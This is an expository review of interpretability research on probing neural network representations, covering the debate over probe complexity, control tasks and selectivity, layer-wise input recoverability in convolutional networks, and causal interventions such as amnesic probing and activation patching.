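People who study language models often train a probe to predict a grammatical property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the model's activation vector for that word. They disagree about whether the probe should be as powerful as possible or deliberately simple.

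Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make the case for power. Let *T* be the property and *R* the representation. If the purpose of probing is to estimate their mutual information, any probe *q* gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R)\;\ge\;H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

The last term is the probe's average loss. The gap between the two sides measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, so a better probe always gives a tighter bound. On this view, limiting the probe only adds error. It also makes no sense to ask whether a probe found grammar in the representation or learned the task itself, because any information the probe uses must be in its input.

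Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same representations. These representations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, whatever the model has learned, as in language models whose states never collide. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and nothing about BERT. They call for a rigorous definition of how easily information can be extracted, and mention the work of Xu and colleagues as a possible one.

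Their experiments support this. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They assumed that BERT's vector for a word in context also identifies the word, which would mean it contains at least as much information about the part of speech as fastText's vector. Yet in Basque, the best of 50 trained probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and only 0.29 with fastText. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, so even powerful probes were partly measuring how hard the information was to extract.

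In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued that high probe accuracy alone is weak evidence of how a representation is organized, because a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in its input. To check for this, they invented control tasks, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. No rule connects the words to their tags, so the probe has to memorize them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

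The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The real task was to choose among 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the random one. Selectivity can also change how layers rank. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% and 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 and 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

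Pimentel and colleagues reply that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. It fell substantially when the probe was applied to a randomly initialized model, so some representations make memorizing easier than others. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that random labels and Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with a degraded representation are equivalent ways to choose a probe, as long as the control is random.

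The two sides are mostly answering different questions. An expressive probe is suitable for testing whether information is present at all, for example whether an attacker could recover private text from activations. Comparing layers that all contain the same information requires a restricted probe, and the result then depends on both the layer and the chosen family of probes. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) came close to this position. It scored representations by the whole trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. On simple labelling tasks, fastText could still appear to encode more than BERT. Contextual representations did much better when the probe had to produce the full grammatical structure of a sentence.

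Simple probes remain common, partly because they work well. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that features from sparse autoencoders do not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks, and it proposes that the architecture makes information linearly readable. Selectivity is also still used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to states taken from a language model's written reasoning. Success rates differ between positions in the reasoning, so a probe could predict success by recognizing the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes outperformed the controls by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for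 Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Recovering the input of a convolutional layer

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) use a decoder to rebuild a layer's input, so nobody has to choose labels, as they would for a label probe. They studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50.

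A convolutional layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time. A 3 × 3 filter on an input with 128 channels reads 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 numbers, and a layer with 128 filters turns them into 128. Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch per image at each layer and recorded the layer's output at that position. They fitted a linear decoder on patches from 40,000 images and tested it on patches from 8,000 others. The recoverability of a layer is

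$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(X,\hat X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

where *X* is the patch and *X̂* its reconstruction. This is usable information from the output to the input for linear Gaussian decoders, as a share of its maximum. Working with patches keeps the decoder small even when the whole layer has hundreds of thousands of activations.

In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer with filters larger than 1 × 1 to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. In MobileNetV2, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last.

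Each figure describes how well the decoder recovers one layer's input from its output, so a value of 0.2 doesn't mean that 20% of the original image survives. The decoder also receives the output at only one position, although neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping patches and could help recover what is missing. In a ResNet, shortcuts also carry activations past the convolutions.

Effective compression predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. To calculate it, Spiridonov and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance in a layer's patches, *k*₉₈, and divided by the number of output channels. This ratio measures how much the layer has to compress its actual input. When the ratio was below 1, recoverability was close to 1 at any depth. Across the networks with enough layers to analyse, the rank correlation between effective compression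 and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91.

Four layers of ResNet50 show why the actual input matters. Each turns 1,152 numbers into 128, so they have the same nominal compression.

| Layer | Nominal compression | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 9 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 9 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 9 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The second layer's patches vary in far fewer directions, so 128 outputs describe them much better.

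### What training adds

A low score could come from the architecture or from training. To separate the two, Spiridonov and colleagues kept each layer's input but replaced its trained weights with random ones. They tested the nine networks and four versions of VGG16 and ResNet18 trained on smaller images. In 10 of the 13, the trained weights preserved less of the input on average than random weights did. The differences (trained minus random) were small, ranging from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Three of the ten negative differences were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which Spiridonov and colleagues consider too small to distinguish from the effect of the choice of decoder.

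A small average difference between trained and random weights can result from larger effects in opposite directions. Each layer's weight matrix has directions (its singular vectors) and strengths along them (its singular values). Copying the trained directions onto random weights raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying the trained strengths lowered it in all 13, and so did adjusting the random units to be active as often as the trained ones. In ResNet50, these three changes shifted recoverability by +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the overall difference between trained and random weights was −0.003.

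Weights trained to reconstruct the patches did better than both classification-trained and random weights in nearly every layer. A layer of the same width could therefore have preserved much of the missing input. Classification training doesn't reward preserving it, but the comparison with random weights gives little sign that such training systematically removes it.

A layer's input can affect recoverability more than its weights do. In the last layer of VGG16, recoverability was 0.98 after training on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two versions was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random weights, so it must come almost entirely from the output of earlier layers.

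### Recoverability against true information

Spiridonov and colleagues also checked recoverability in a setting where they could compute the true information. They used 3 × 3 patches of black and white pixels, which have at most 512 possible values, and passed them through many small encoders. They added noise to the encoders' outputs, because otherwise nearly every encoder would have kept all the information.

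The rank correlation between recoverability and the information retained was 0.97 with the best possible decoder, 0.90 with a linear decoder plus a small network, and 0.85 with a linear decoder alone. The linear decoder did worst on the comparison most relevant to the main results, which was between an encoder trained for a classification task and a random one. It identified the more informative encoder in 68% of these pairs, compared with 90% for the best possible decoder.

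The choice of decoder also affects the results on real networks. In layers that compress their input, larger decoders kept recovering more information, so the reported values are lower bounds. Comparisons between trained and random weights depended less on the decoder. In 18 of 20 tested layers, the difference had the same sign with the linear decoder as with the largest one.

A more basic difference is that *R*² gives more weight to input directions with larger variance. Suppose the input has three independent Gaussian directions with variances of 100, 1 and 1. One encoder passes on only the first direction, and another passes on only the other two. Both add noise to each direction they pass on, with a variance equal to 1% of that direction's variance. The first encoder carries 3.3 bits of information about the input and has an *R*² of 0.97. The second carries twice as much information,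 6.7 bits, but has an *R*² of 0.02.

This reversal also occurs with realistic inputs. Spiridonov and colleagues built Gaussian models of the patches in four ResNet18 layers. In two of those layers, the trained filters carried less mutual information than random filters but had higher recoverability at low noise. The trained filters favoured high-variance directions. Whether they preserve the input better depends on how much small variations matter to the person asking.

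### Recoverable information that the network ignores

A decoder shows what information can be recovered from a layer, but later layers may not use that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. A decoder may also succeed by using a property that is correlated with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a decoder for grammatical categories can rely on the identity of the word, since many words nearly always belong to one category. It proposes reconstructing the activations from the candidate properties instead, which shows how much each property contributes.

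To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this by removing a property from BERT's last layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common value. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. With the layer intact, it did so 94% of the time. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

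| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the starts of phrases with far higher accuracy than the 59% achieved by always guessing the most common answer, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much those predictions depended on a property.

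Interventions need controls as much as probes do. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion. For detailed parts of speech, the original method had applied 765 projections in a space of 768 dimensions, which left little of the layer intact. A more precise method removed only 45 directions, one per category. Word prediction accuracy then fell to 65%, compared with 94% after deleting 45 random directions. BERT does use the part of speech, but the original drop to 12% greatly overstated how much. These methods also remove only what a linear classifier can find, so later nonlinear layers could in principle still use what remains.

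Small networks allow a cleaner test because the correct computation is known. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer Transformers on nested brackets of many types. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could read nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in those versions. Blocking the model's attention to the most recent open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking attention to a random position. Further interventions suggested that the attention step uses the deleted directions, so the model may use depth without needing it.

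Information can also affect a network's output when a probe barely detects it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one input into the network's run on another. In the middle layers, copying the activations of a single shape from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. Linear probes could only weakly decode the total count from such activations. In the last layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but copying the shape's activations no longer changed the answer.

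Huang and Chang suggest that by then the network had already moved the count to the separate vector it uses to make its prediction. The copies left behind were easy to decode but had no further effect. Patching is limited too, because it shows that an activation influences the answer but not what the activation represents. On images with three or four shapes, patching often moved the answer towards the right count without reaching it, which fits the weak probe results for the middle layers.
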